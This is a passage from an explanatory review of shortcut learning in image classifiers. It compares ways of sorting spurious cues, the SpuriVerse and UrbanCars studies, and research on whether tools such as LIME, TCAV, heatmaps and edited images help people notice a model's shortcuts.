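| Blurred background | Outside the object | Lack of fine detail | Lens setting | Yes, though few would think of it as a clue |
| White studio backdrop | Outside the object | Plain colour | The photographer hung it up | Yes |
| Chest drain | Across the chest wall and lung | Thin line | Treatment | Yes, with training |
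| Watermark on a carton | Across the picture, including the object | Writing | Someone printed it on the finished picture | Yes |
| JPEG compression | Everywhere | Regularities in pixel values | Saving the file | Not usually at high quality |

Graffiti, which *Invisible Shortcuts* mentions as a known cue for freight cars, fits none of the three kinds well. It is on the car rather than in the background, it is not the car's own texture, and it is not an artifact of how the picture was taken.

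Which kind a cue belongs to can also depend on the label. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) tested ImageNet classifiers on photographs that contain a cue but not the object, and the classifiers consistently gave the object's label. One such cue, a jet of water, counted towards both "fountain", where it is part of the object, and "fireboat", where it only accompanies the object.

### Sorting by the model's mistake

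Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, started from wrong answers instead of a list of suspected cues. They built their test, SpuriVerse, in five steps:

1. They gave GPT-4o 55,911 multiple-choice questions about pictures and collected its 11,225 wrong answers.
2. GPT-4o picked out 1,717 errors that a spurious correlation might explain and suggested the cue. Two of the researchers reviewed these and kept 194.
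3. For each remaining error, GPT-4o described two scenes with the same right answer, one with the cue and one without.
4. An image generator made ten pictures from each description, and people checked them.
5. The researchers tested three models on both sets of pictures. They kept a correlation if the cue lowered at least one model's accuracy by 30 points or more.

For example, a model might answer "rainy" because someone is holding an umbrella, even though the sun is shining. The new pictures would all show sunny weather, half of them with an umbrella.

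The process left 124 correlations, though some may have passed by luck. With ten pictures in each set, a difference of 30 points is only three pictures. A model that was right half the time on both sets would show a difference that large about 13% of the time, and testing three models gave each correlation three chances to show one.

GPT-4.5 then sorted the correlations into six categories, and the researchers checked the result.

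| Category | Example of an error |
|---|---|
| Visual predominance | Overlooking a person sitting in the corner because another is jumping in the centre |
| Object co-occurrence | Labelling a person with ski poles as skiing when they are walking |
| Contextual cues | Describing a person near a lake as wet |
| Physical properties | Mistaking a scarf for a stuffed toy |
| Visual resemblance | Mistaking a mannequin for a person |
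| Spatial relationships | Labelling a person as kicking another because their legs are close together |

Visual predominance accounts for 37.1% of the correlations and object co-occurrence for 33.1%. Only two correlations concern spatial relationships.

Object co-occurrence and contextual cues together cover much of what other researchers call background, and physical properties include texture. But a model can mistake a mannequin for a person without relying on a correlation, since the two look alike. One watermark studied by Boreiko and colleagues caused errors through both correlation and resemblance. In ImageNet, 53 of the 1,300 training pictures of Granny Smith apples carry the watermark of iStockphoto, a picture agency. When Boreiko and colleagues added this watermark to test pictures, a ResNet-50 labelled more pictures of other things "granny smith". Its overall accuracy also fell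 from 76.0% to 62.3%, partly because lines in the watermark look like a bow or a safety pin.

SpuriVerse has no category for artifacts, and its method was very unlikely to find invisible ones, because GPT-4o had to name each cue and people had to agree.

Yang and colleagues tested 15 vision-language models on the 124 original questions. The best two scored 37.9%, below the 40.7% expected from guessing. On random questions from the same sources, the 15 models scored between 64.0% and 85.5%. GPT-4o scored 15.3% on the original questions, but this is not a fair measure because the researchers had chosen questions it got wrong. The other models may also have found these questions hard for reasons besides the cue. On the generated pictures with the cue, the best model, o4-mini, scored 51.5%. Most of these models now have successors.

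Warning GPT-4o about spurious cues and asking it to describe them before answering raised its score on the original questions from 16.1% to 41.9%. Asking it to reason step by step raised the score to only 25.0%.

### What each scheme is good for

Sorting shortcuts by place helps in choosing a test or remedy, because cropping and background swapping work only on cues outside the object. Sorting by visual form helps in choosing edits, such as repainting surfaces to disturb texture. Sorting by origin helps predict when a correlation will end. The shop's white backdrop may stop appearing with shoes when the shop changes its studio, and a drain will be missing from images of patients who have not yet been treated. Juodelyte and colleagues' medical taxonomy mostly refines sorting by origin, separating cues that come from the patient from those that come from the surroundings.

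*Invisible Shortcuts* divides cues into visible and invisible ones, which helps in deciding whether people can look for a cue or need software to find it. SpuriVerse's categories are more useful for describing the errors of general-purpose models, because nobody knows their training data well enough to list its correlations.

Researchers can also sort shortcuts by where they appear inside a network. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) attached probes to successive blocks of a medical vision-language model. In one collection, confidence in pneumothorax was similar for X-rays with and without drains until the thirteenth block and differed after it, consistent with earlier evidence that small, localised cues matter in later layers. In another collection, confidence rose in earlier blocks, but the group with drains contained only four cases of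 pneumothorax.

### Repairing one shortcut at a time

A network may rely on several shortcuts at once, so reducing one could lead it to rely more on another. To test this, Li and colleagues made UrbanCars, a set of pictures with a car in the centre, a scene behind it and another object on the right. The network must tell "urban" cars, such as sedans, from "country" cars, such as trucks. In training, the background (for example, an alley behind a sedan) and the other object (such as a fire hydrant or a cow) each match the type of car 95% of the time, independently of each other. Both match in 90.25% of pictures and neither does in 0.25%.

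An ordinarily trained ResNet-50 scored 97.6% on pictures with the same proportions. Its accuracy was 15.3 points lower when only the background was mismatched, 11.2 points lower when only the object was, and 69.2 points lower when both were. We would expect this steep fall if the model combines evidence, because each cue multiplies the odds by 19. One right cue and one wrong cue cancel out, so the prediction depends on the car. When both cues are wrong, the odds are 361 to 1 against the right answer.

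Li and colleagues then tried remedies that use labels for only one of the cues, and the gap for the other cue grew in every case. The table shows two of these remedies, with accuracies calculated from the published gaps. DI learns a separate final classifier for each kind of background. SUBG discards training pictures until the object no longer predicts the car.

| Training | Both cues match | Only object mismatched | Only background mismatched | Both mismatched |
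|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99% | 86% | 82% | 28% |
| DI, with background labels | 96% | 68% | 97% | 70% |
| SUBG, with object labels | 96% | 96% | 33% | 31% |

By Li and colleagues' measure, DI more than doubled reliance on the object, because accuracy with only the object mismatched fell from 86% in the ordinary network to 68% with DI. But in the ordinary network, a matching background had compensated for the wrong object. When the background was already wrong, changing the object as well lowered accuracy by 54 points in the ordinary network and only 27 with DI. Averaged over matching and mismatched backgrounds, the drop was 33 points in the ordinary network and 28 with DI, so DI mostly removed a background cue that had masked the network's reliance on the object.

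SUBG increased reliance on the other cue. The average drop in accuracy from changing the background rose from about 37 points to 64. SUBG also discards roughly nine tenths of the training pictures, which may make models more likely to rely on an easy cue.

When both cues were labeled, all the methods of this kind reduced both gaps, though DI's accuracy on data with familiar proportions fell to 89.0%. Complete labels are rare in practice. CheXpert, a large collection of chest X-rays, has no labels for drains, so *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) trained a network to supply them and discarded the X-rays for which its predictions were uncertain.

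Some remedies infer the shortcut from the predictions of a partly trained network, which depend on when training stops. After one pass through UrbanCars, the network's predictions matched the background 82.6% of the time and the object 60.6%. After two passes, both figures were about 71%. EIIL, one such method, increased the object gap when it used the network from the first pass and the background gap when it used the one from the second.

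The trade-off was much smaller when Li and colleagues retrained the last layer on ImageNet. Kirichenko and colleagues had already used this method to reduce reliance on backgrounds. Lower figures in the table mean less reliance on the cue.

| Altered pictures used in retraining | Extra accuracy on watermarked cartons | Accuracy lost on repainted pictures | Background gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 points | 69.4 points | 5.2 points |
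| Watermarked | 14 points | 69.3 points | 5.3 points |
| Repainted | 36 points | 64.0 points | 5.7 points |
| Swapped backgrounds | 36 points | 68.4 points | 4.7 points |
| All three, with separate last layers | 10 points | 61.0 points | 3.8 points |

The six-point rise for cartons comes from only three pictures, and the background gap never grew by more than half a point. Swapping backgrounds also slightly reduced the loss on repainted pictures. These results are weak evidence that repairing one shortcut makes another worse.

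The last row shows Li and colleagues' own remedy, which trains a separate final layer for each kind of altered picture and a classifier that sets how much weight each layer gets. Even a single final layer trained on all the altered pictures did better than ordinary retraining on every measure in the table. Both approaches require people to know the kinds of shortcut in advance.

### When one repair carries over

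*Invisible Shortcuts* reports the opposite pattern and says it contradicts Li and colleagues' result. The researchers trained the corrective layer to hide only compression, but it also lowered a ResNet-50's distraction by resizing (from 4.2 to 2.3 points) and by camera type (from 3.5 to 2.3).

The two teams studied different cues, so both results could be right. Compression, resizing and cameras leave traces that have features in common, and a layer that suppresses those features can weaken all the traces at once. But a fire hydrant and an alley have little in common, so hiding one leaves the other intact.

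The training also differed. In UrbanCars, the network learned to predict car types while the other cue still matched 95% of the time, so relying on that cue lowered its error. The corrective layer's training used no class labels and kept the network's output close to the original, so it did not reward finding a replacement cue.

This explanation does not cover the other remedy in *Invisible Shortcuts*, blurring and recolouring the training pictures, because that training did use class labels. Blurring and recolouring also reduced all three distractions, but they disturbed many kinds of fine detail at once. They raised accuracy from 34.5% to 37.7% on ImageNet-R, a collection of cartoons, paintings and other renditions that Li and colleagues used as a test of texture. The researchers did not measure reliance on backgrounds or watermarks.

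Repairs can carry over between visible cues too. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned two models on generated pictures from some of their correlations and tested them on others. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy on the original questions about these other correlations rose from 35.2% to 78.4%. Its accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 81.2% to 67.2%, which they interpret as a sign that models depend on shortcuts for their usual performance. But the obvious answer was wrong for every fine-tuning picture, so the model may have learned to avoid obvious answers. Mixing ordinary questions into the fine-tuning gave 64.8% accuracy on the other correlations and 74.5% on ordinary questions.

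How repairing one shortcut affects the others therefore seems to depend less on whether people can see the cue than on whether the cues share a signal and whether the remaining ones still help the model during training. To test this, researchers could tie both compression and background to the label in one training set, then repair only the compression shortcut, once with class labels and once without. They would need to measure reliance on the background both when compression matches the label and when it does not, to avoid the problem with the gaps in UrbanCars.

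## What makes a shortcut easy or hard for people to notice

To notice a shortcut, a person has to see the cue in a picture, realise that it tends to appear with the label across many pictures, and suspect that the model uses it. The source tag on a horse picture is easy to read, but a person has to look at enough pictures to find that it often appears with horses and rarely with anything else. Even then, they may assume that the model ignores a line of small print.

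The steps can also happen in another order. Winkler and colleagues suspected surgical ink before they tested its effect. A warning or an explanation tool can also supply a step that someone would otherwise miss. This division into seeing, linking and suspecting is an interpretation, and none of the studies described below measured the three separately.

### Where people fail to notice each kind

The table gives the step at which people seem most likely to fail.

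| Kind of shortcut | Likely point of failure | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Invisible trace, such as a compression setting | Seeing the cue | The eye cannot resolve it |
| Rare mark, such as a source tag | Linking it with the label | Few pictures have it |
| Texture, such as an elephant's skin | Suspecting the model | The surface belongs to the object |
| Plausible context, such as water around a boat | Suspecting the model | People use such context too |
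| Artifact of one field, such as a chest drain | Suspecting the model, for anyone outside the field | Only an expert knows that it comes from treatment |

Looking at more images does not help people notice a shortcut if the trace it relies on is invisible to them. Radiologists examine X-rays for a living and still cannot see what allows networks to predict race from them.

With a rare mark, the number of pictures matters a great deal. For example, iStockphoto's watermark is on a share $q$ of about 4% of ImageNet's training pictures of Granny Smith apples. If someone looks at $n$ of these pictures at random, the chance of seeing the watermark at least twice is about

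$$1 - (1-q)^n - nq(1-q)^{n-1}$$

A person who looks at 20 pictures of apples has a 57% chance of seeing the watermark at least once, but only about a 20% chance of seeing it at least twice. A single watermark looks like an accident. Several show that the mark is fairly common among apples, but the person also has to look at other classes to learn that it is less common there.

A mark can be common in its class and still escape notice. Li and colleagues reported the Chinese writing on cartons as a new finding in 2022, after researchers had been using ImageNet for over a decade. Few people look through all 1,000 of its classes. Liu and He's participants noticed some differences between image collections, but these rarely helped them tell which collection a particular picture came from.

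Texture and plausible context are easy to see and to link with the label, since most people know that elephants have wrinkled skin and that boats float on water. But people may not suspect that a model relies on the skin, because they recognise elephants mainly by shape and may assume the model does too. Water around a boat seems like reasonable evidence, so a model that uses it doesn't look faulty until someone tests it on a picture of a boat on a trailer.

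Expertise helps people recognise a chest drain as a shortcut, because radiologists know that doctors insert the drain after finding the collapsed lung. Someone without that training may take the drain for a sign of the disease, or fail to recognise it as a separate object. Expertise can also give false reassurance. Sourget and colleagues' glaucoma networks seemed to rely on the optic disc, where a doctor would look, but they were sensitive to the size of the visible area around it.

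### Snow behind the wolves

The best-known case of people noticing a shortcut with the help of explanations comes from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*. They introduced LIME, a method that explains one answer at a time by fitting a simple model to the classifier's behaviour near that input. For a picture, it divides the image into patches and makes many copies with different patches hidden. It then records the classifier's output for each copy and fits a sum:

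$$f(x_z) \approx \beta_0 + \sum_i \beta_i z_i$$

Here $z_i$ is 1 if patch $i$ is visible and 0 if it is hidden, and $\beta_i$ is how much that patch adds to the output. Suppose a classifier gives "wolf" a probability of 0.9 for the whole picture, 0.3 with the snow hidden and 0.9 with the animal's face hidden. The snow then gets a $\beta$ of about 0.6 and the face about zero, so LIME displays the snow.

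Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using pictures in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They showed people the classifier's answers and asked whether they trusted it in the real world, why, and which features they thought it used. Seeing explanations of those answers led people to name the snow.

A model's answers alone can look convincing. Singh's slides on this work, *Explaining Black-Box Machine Learning Predictions*, first show a series of wolf and husky predictions with only one mistake, which a viewer could attribute to how similar the two animals look. The slides then reveal that the classifier the researchers had built was detecting snow.

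The snow shortcut was easy to notice in this study. Snow is large and familiar, it appeared with every wolf, and most people would agree that it is not part of a wolf. The explanation highlighted the snow, and one of the questions prompted people to think about features. The study shows that explanations can help people notice an obvious cue, but not how well they would help with a rare or unfamiliar one. The classifier was also always faulty, so the study could not show whether explanations would make people distrust a sound one.

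### Judging a model of dog breeds

Adebayo and colleagues wanted to know why such demonstrations succeed when people often struggle to find faults with the same kinds of tool. They asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to judge models that labelled ten breeds of dog. Some were sound, and others relied on a cue that the researchers had planted in one class.

The researchers told one randomly chosen group about possible spurious cues and gave the other group no warning. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend the model for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), and gave a reason. In the control condition, they saw only the model's answers. The other conditions added one of three kinds of explanation:

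- **SmoothGrad** makes a heatmap of how sensitive the answer is to each pixel, averaged over 50 copies of the picture with added noise.
- **TCAV** measures how much a named concept, such as floppy ears, affects a class.
- **Influence functions** find the training pictures that most affected an answer.

The table gives the median ratings.

| What people saw | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
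|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

People rejected the faulty model only when they had both a warning and TCAV. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the explanations helped people detect a shortcut they did not know about, and that most did not help even with a warning.

The explanations may still have raised some doubt about the faulty model without leading people to reject it. With SmoothGrad or TCAV, its median rating was one point below the sound model's, whether or not people had a warning. Without a warning, ratings of the faulty model also differed significantly from those in the control condition for all three kinds of explanation. With TCAV, the warning lowered the median ratings of both models by a point, so the median of 2 may partly reflect general caution.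 A median on a five-point scale is also a coarse measure, and a difference of one point is weak evidence.

TCAV also does some of the noticing for the viewer. To test for a tag, someone first collects pictures with the tag and trains a linear probe to separate them from others by the activity $h$ in one layer. This gives a direction $\theta_c$ for the concept. The sensitivity of class $k$ to the tag is then

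$$S = \nabla_{h} f_k(x) \cdot \theta_c$$

which is positive if moving the activity towards "tag" raises the score for the class. Whoever puts the tag on the chart has already seen it and thought of testing it. When Adebayo and colleagues compared only the scores for concepts unrelated to the planted cues, they could not distinguish the faulty model from the sound one.

It is also unclear which cue participants had to find. The experiments used three: a text tag, a pair of vertical stripes and a blurred background. The paper does not report which of these each participant saw or give separate ratings for them. It describes TCAV as effective for visible cues, so some participants probably saw the tag or the stripes. If others saw the blur, the medians combine ratings from an easier task and a harder one.

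The two studies' results are mostly compatible. Ribeiro and colleagues asked people to name a feature, whereas Adebayo and colleagues asked for a decision about the whole model, and someone can notice an odd feature and still think the model is good enough to use. The snow in Ribeiro's study accompanied one of only two classes, while the planted cue in Adebayo's accompanied one breed in ten, so many pictures would have shown no sign of it. Adebayo and colleagues advise anyone using a heatmap to choose a picture that contains the suspected cue and to explain the class that the cue accompanies, two conditions the snow pictures already met.

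People who were warned and saw heatmaps still gave the faulty model a median rating of 3, although they knew roughly what sort of problem to look for. The snow study gives no reason to expect this result.

### A blur that counts as "non-visible"

Adebayo and colleagues call a blurred background behind a dog a "non-visible" cue, although anyone can see the blur. Their heatmap measurements suggest what they mean. They compared the heatmaps of faulty models with an ideal heatmap that marks only the planted cue, using a visual similarity measure on which identical images score 1. Each range below covers four heatmap methods.

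| Pictures | Similarity to ideal heatmap, tag | Similarity to ideal heatmap, blur |
|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays | 0.65–0.81 | 0.13–0.21 |
| Knee X-rays | 0.47–0.76 | 0.13–0.31 |
| Dogs | 0.71–0.88 | 0.29–0.35 |

The blur is hard to see in the heatmap, whether or not it is easy to see in the picture. The heatmaps did poorly with dogs, where the blur should be plain, as well as with hand X-rays, where people might overlook it because the dark area around the hand has little detail to lose. However, an appendix gives much higher figures for blur in hand X-rays under a differently named measure, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

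Even an ideal heatmap would do little to help people notice that a model relies on background blur. Unlike a tag, which has edges and a definite place, the blur is a lack of detail across the whole background. A heatmap that marked all of the background would look the same as one for a model that relied on grass, and most viewers would conclude that the model used the grass. People see the blur but are likely to take it for an ordinary feature of a photograph, so they don't link it with the label.

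### When heatmaps mislead

Heatmaps can also make people suspect a shortcut that is not there. Adebayo and colleagues gave tagged dog pictures to a model that had passed their test for not relying on the tag. Its heatmaps had a similarity of 0.73 to 0.81 to the ideal heatmap for a model that relies on the tag. Heatmaps from a model that did rely on it scored 0.71 to 0.88. A viewer who sees the tag highlighted therefore cannot tell which model made the heatmap. Someone has to remove the tag and check whether the model's answer changes, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with horse pictures.

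For pictures without the tag, however, three of the four methods produced heatmaps with a similarity of only 0.32 to 0.42 between the faulty and sound models, which is close to what Adebayo and colleagues call weak similarity. These heatmaps could not highlight the tag because it wasn't in the picture, so people could notice something odd about them and still not know what was wrong.

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, dispute the general conclusion and argue that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown spurious correlations. The two positions are easier to reconcile if we distinguish the information an explanation contains from what a person can learn from it. A program that compares many heatmaps could detect a difference that means nothing to someone looking at a few.

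### Place without size or surface

A heatmap shows which part of an image a model relies on, but not which property of that part matters. If it marks an elephant's side, the model could be using the outline, the wrinkles or the grey colour. *Shortcut Detection with Variational Autoencoders* (Müller, Roschmann and colleagues, 2023) gives a similar example with pictures of lemons labelled by quality. Close-ups tended to show bad lemons and distant shots good ones. The heatmaps marked brown patches on the bad lemons and the background around the good ones. Brown patches are fair evidence of a bad lemon, and nothing in these heatmaps would make a viewer think of zoom.

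In CelebA's face images, the heatmaps highlighted hair, foreheads and eyes. A face model could reasonably use these regions, so the heatmaps look reassuring, but none made it obvious that a person's sex was linked to the label.

A tool from 2026 gets more out of heatmaps by comparing three networks. In *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups for Auditing Vision Model Bias*, Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026) audit a network for its reliance on a known attribute, such as the background in Waterbirds. They train a second network on data in which the attribute is roughly balanced, and a third to predict the attribute itself. For each picture, they divide the three heatmaps into a grid and rank the squares. They then calculate

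$$\rho_{\text{shortcut}} = \operatorname{corr}\left(r_{u|w},\; r_{v|w}\right)$$

where $u$, $v$ and $w$ are the rankings from the audited network, the attribute network and the balanced network. The term $r_{u|w}$ is the part of $u$ that $w$ does not predict, and $r_{v|w}$ is the same for $v$. A high value means that the audited network and the attribute network rely on similar places, beyond what the task seems to require.

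Achara and colleagues then group pictures with similar patterns. Their method separates evidence tied to the attribute from evidence for the task, whereas Lapuschkin and colleagues' SpRAy left people to work out which groups showed a shortcut. It can also show a pattern that an average over the whole collection would hide, which should help people link a rare cue with the label. However, someone must name the attribute first, and Achara and colleagues acknowledge that cues tied to demographic groups can be too diffuse to assign to particular regions.

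### Galleries and words

Another way to help people link a cue with a label is to show them many pictures that share it. The last layer of a typical classifier calculates the score for class $k$ as a weighted sum of features:

$$s_k(x) = b_k + \sum_j w_{kj}\,\phi_j(x)$$

Researchers can find out what feature $j$ responds to by displaying the pictures with the highest values of $\phi_j$. If the feature raises the score for "fireboat" and these pictures all contain jets of water, people can quickly name the cue because they see the pictures together instead of coming across them one by one.

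Singla and Feizi used this approach in Salient ImageNet. People looked at the pictures that most strongly activated each feature and judged whether the feature was part of the object or only appeared alongside it. Heatmaps then marked where the feature was in many more pictures. Because of this step, Müller and colleagues count Salient ImageNet among the methods limited to cues that appear in a specific part of an image.

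In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus and colleagues used combinations of features instead of single ones, and asked people to judge the pictures that activated each combination most strongly. These pictures alone leave some doubt about which cue the model uses, because pictures of fireboats with water jets also share boats, sky and open water. Testing the model on pictures that contain the cue but not the object helps to settle this.

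People can miss a cue even when they look at a gallery of images that share it. If the cue is a compression setting, the images look like a random selection. If it is a texture, people may see it but have no word for it, or assume that it belongs there.

Galleries of influential training pictures can also falsely reassure people. Adebayo and colleagues measured how often the pictures that most affected an answer came from the right class. The share was higher in the faulty models, even though a high share looks like a sign of a healthy model. To discover the tag, someone would have to start with a tagged picture and notice that the influential pictures had tags too. Heatmaps may be no better. Adebayo and colleagues cite a large study by Nguyen and colleagues in which people did no better with heatmaps than with similar training pictures.

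Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues (2026), in *UNBOX*, replace the gallery with a list of words. Their method needs no training pictures and no access to the inside of the classifier, so people could use it on a commercial service that returns its confidence in each class:

1. An image generator makes a picture from a short description, starting with "a picture of a random object".
2. The classifier returns its confidence in the class under study.
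3. One language model suggests changes, based on whether the confidence is rising, and another rewrites the description.
4. Once a description reaches a set level of confidence, the program tests its words one at a time and keeps the best five.

The program can repeat this up to 1,000 times at about 15 seconds each, so one class may take four hours. The results suggested that water, waves and sea animals often trigger the label "snorkel" in a ResNet-50. In a transformer, classrooms triggered "library" and scenes of typing triggered "space bar".

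These words are candidates that still need checking. The threshold in these experiments was only 1%, so a word could make the list without being enough to produce the label. A generated picture of "water" may also contain a swimmer with a snorkel, so the water may not be what produced the label.

The evidence is better for the words the method found on Waterbirds, which included "branch" for landbirds and "water" for waterbirds. Carnemolla and colleagues used these words to sort the training pictures, then retrained the classifier. Its accuracy in the worst group was 88.6%, compared with 62.6% for ordinary training and 89.9% for a similar method that used the true groups.

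The method does worst on visual cues that people also struggle to put into words. It failed on "howler monkey", a class in which many pictures show dense foliage with subtle patterns. Carnemolla and colleagues explain that such cues are hard to describe, so changing the description barely affects the classifier's confidence.

### Edited pictures

An edited picture can show what a cue looks like as well as where it is. When Boreiko and colleagues edited pictures towards a chosen class, cage bars appeared for "white shark" and a watermark for "granny smith". A person can notice either cue without having suspected it, because unexpected objects such as bars are easy to see where a shark should be.

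How visible the cue is depends on the classifier. With an ordinary ResNet-50, the method can reach high confidence by changing pixels in ways that mean nothing to people. Boreiko and colleagues therefore used a network trained to resist such tiny changes. Its accuracy on ImageNet was only 57.5%, so researchers have to test whether other networks also use the cues that appear in its pictures. One such test added the watermark to pictures given to an ordinary ResNet-50.

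The result also depends on how the researchers measure the size of a change. They used the distance

$$d(x, x_0) = \Big(\sum_i |x_i - x_{0,i}|^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

With $p = 2$, changing one pixel by 1 and changing 100 pixels by 0.1 each both give a distance of 1, so faint changes can spread over the whole picture. With $p = 1$, the single-pixel change still has a distance of 1 but the spread-out change has a distance of 10, which favours a few pixels with extreme colours. Boreiko and colleagues chose $p = 1.5$, which gives the spread-out change a distance of about 2.2, because it kept most changes on the object and made them look more natural. This makes the pictures easier to understand, but a diffuse cue, such as a slight change of light across the background, may be less likely to appear.

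Müller and colleagues use generated pictures to show properties such as size. They train a network called a variational autoencoder, which compresses each picture to 10 or 32 numbers and rebuilds it from them. Training encourages each number to represent a separate property. They find the numbers that differ most between classes, then vary one and look at the rebuilt pictures. In the lemon pictures, varying one number made the lemon grow or shrink, which a viewer can recognise as zoom. In a collection of COVID-19 X-rays, another number changed how close the patient appeared to the scanner.

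A person would have needed to review only the three most predictive numbers to find the shortcut in each of the six collections, one of which contained audio. The researchers believe the lemon shortcut was new, but they already knew of others, and known shortcuts are easier to recognise. The method helps people see cues and find links in the data, but it doesn't examine the classifier they want to check, so someone still has to test whether the classifier uses the cue. The rebuilt pictures are only 128 pixels wide, so they are unlikely to show fine traces of a camera or file format.

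In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2026) describe a tool that adds a disease to a real chest X-ray from a written instruction. They used it to check whether models treat one disease as a cue for another, a shortcut that even doctors may not suspect. For example, they added fluid in the lungs to an X-ray without any findings and checked whether a model's score for a hernia changed. In every model they tested, adding one condition changed the scores for the others. A doctor might accept such a score without question, because sick patients often have several conditions at once.

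The edits sometimes added unintended conditions. An enlarged heart appeared in 35% to 50% of the pictures for most of the conditions that Cooke and colleagues added, and in 92% of those with added fluid in the lungs, so a higher score for an enlarged heart may have been correct. A change in the hernia score is harder to explain this way, because readers who examined the pictures found few unintended conditions that were medically unrelated to the added one. Training on the edited pictures reduced the problem, but because each edit added only one disease, the new model tended to make a milder error in the opposite direction, underestimating a condition when another was present.

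### Checking a list of suspects

People who suspect several cues can name them as concepts and compare them with ICON, the measure that Rane and colleagues tested on the microscope-lens mark. ICON also measures how much of a layer's activity none of the listed concepts explains. If age, sex and scanner together explain only a small part, the list may be incomplete. The unexplained part could include an unknown shortcut, but it could also be genuine signs of disease or a listed concept that the network encodes in a complex way.

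One test of ICON used a network that predicted binge drinking from brain scans of middle-aged and older people. The network was right 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Out of 30 named concepts, ICON identified sex as a shortcut, whereas an ordinary probe gave an ambiguous result. No one could have seen this shortcut by looking at the scans, but ICON could find it only because the researchers had included sex in the list.

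### Which tool suits which kind

The table matches tools to kinds of shortcut. The matches are partly inferred from how the tools work, since none of these studies compared all the tools on the same shortcuts.

| Kind of shortcut | Tools likely to help | Tools likely to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Background or accompanying object | Heatmaps, galleries, word lists | Heatmaps, if the cue is blur or light and not an object |
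| Texture | Edits that change only the surface | Heatmaps and word lists |
| Size or zoom | Series of generated pictures | Heatmaps |
| Rare visible mark | Groups of heatmaps, galleries, edited pictures | Looking at a few random pictures |
| Artifact of one field | Galleries or edited pictures, with an expert | The same tools without an expert |
| Invisible trace | Software that measures or changes pixel values | Any tool that relies on people seeing the cue |

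A tool can also help people notice a pattern without helping them judge whether it is a shortcut. A gallery may let anyone see that a thin tube appears in most X-rays of collapsed lungs, but a layperson won't know that the tube is a treatment. Müller and colleagues argue that people have to judge whether a link is legitimate, because this may take knowledge of the world that is not in the dataset.

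### Tests with people

Researchers have rarely tested whether these tools lead people to that judgement. Boreiko and colleagues asked 18 machine-learning researchers to assess edited versions of 94 pictures. They found meaningful features of the new class in 63.1% of the pictures made with $p = 1.5$, and judged 38.2% to be realistic. Cooke and colleagues had a radiologist and a radiology resident examine 800 edited X-rays between them, and 93% looked realistic. In both studies, the participants assessed the quality of the pictures and did not have to find a shortcut in a model. Carnemolla and colleagues list human validation among their contributions, but their results come from automatic measures and their own examples.

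Realistic pictures are useful because a person may dismiss an obviously fake one. But a radiologist can find an edited X-ray convincing and still not suspect that the model has used one disease as a clue to another. To learn whether a tool helps, researchers would have to give people both sound and faulty models, as Adebayo and colleagues did, and count false alarms as well as the shortcuts people find.
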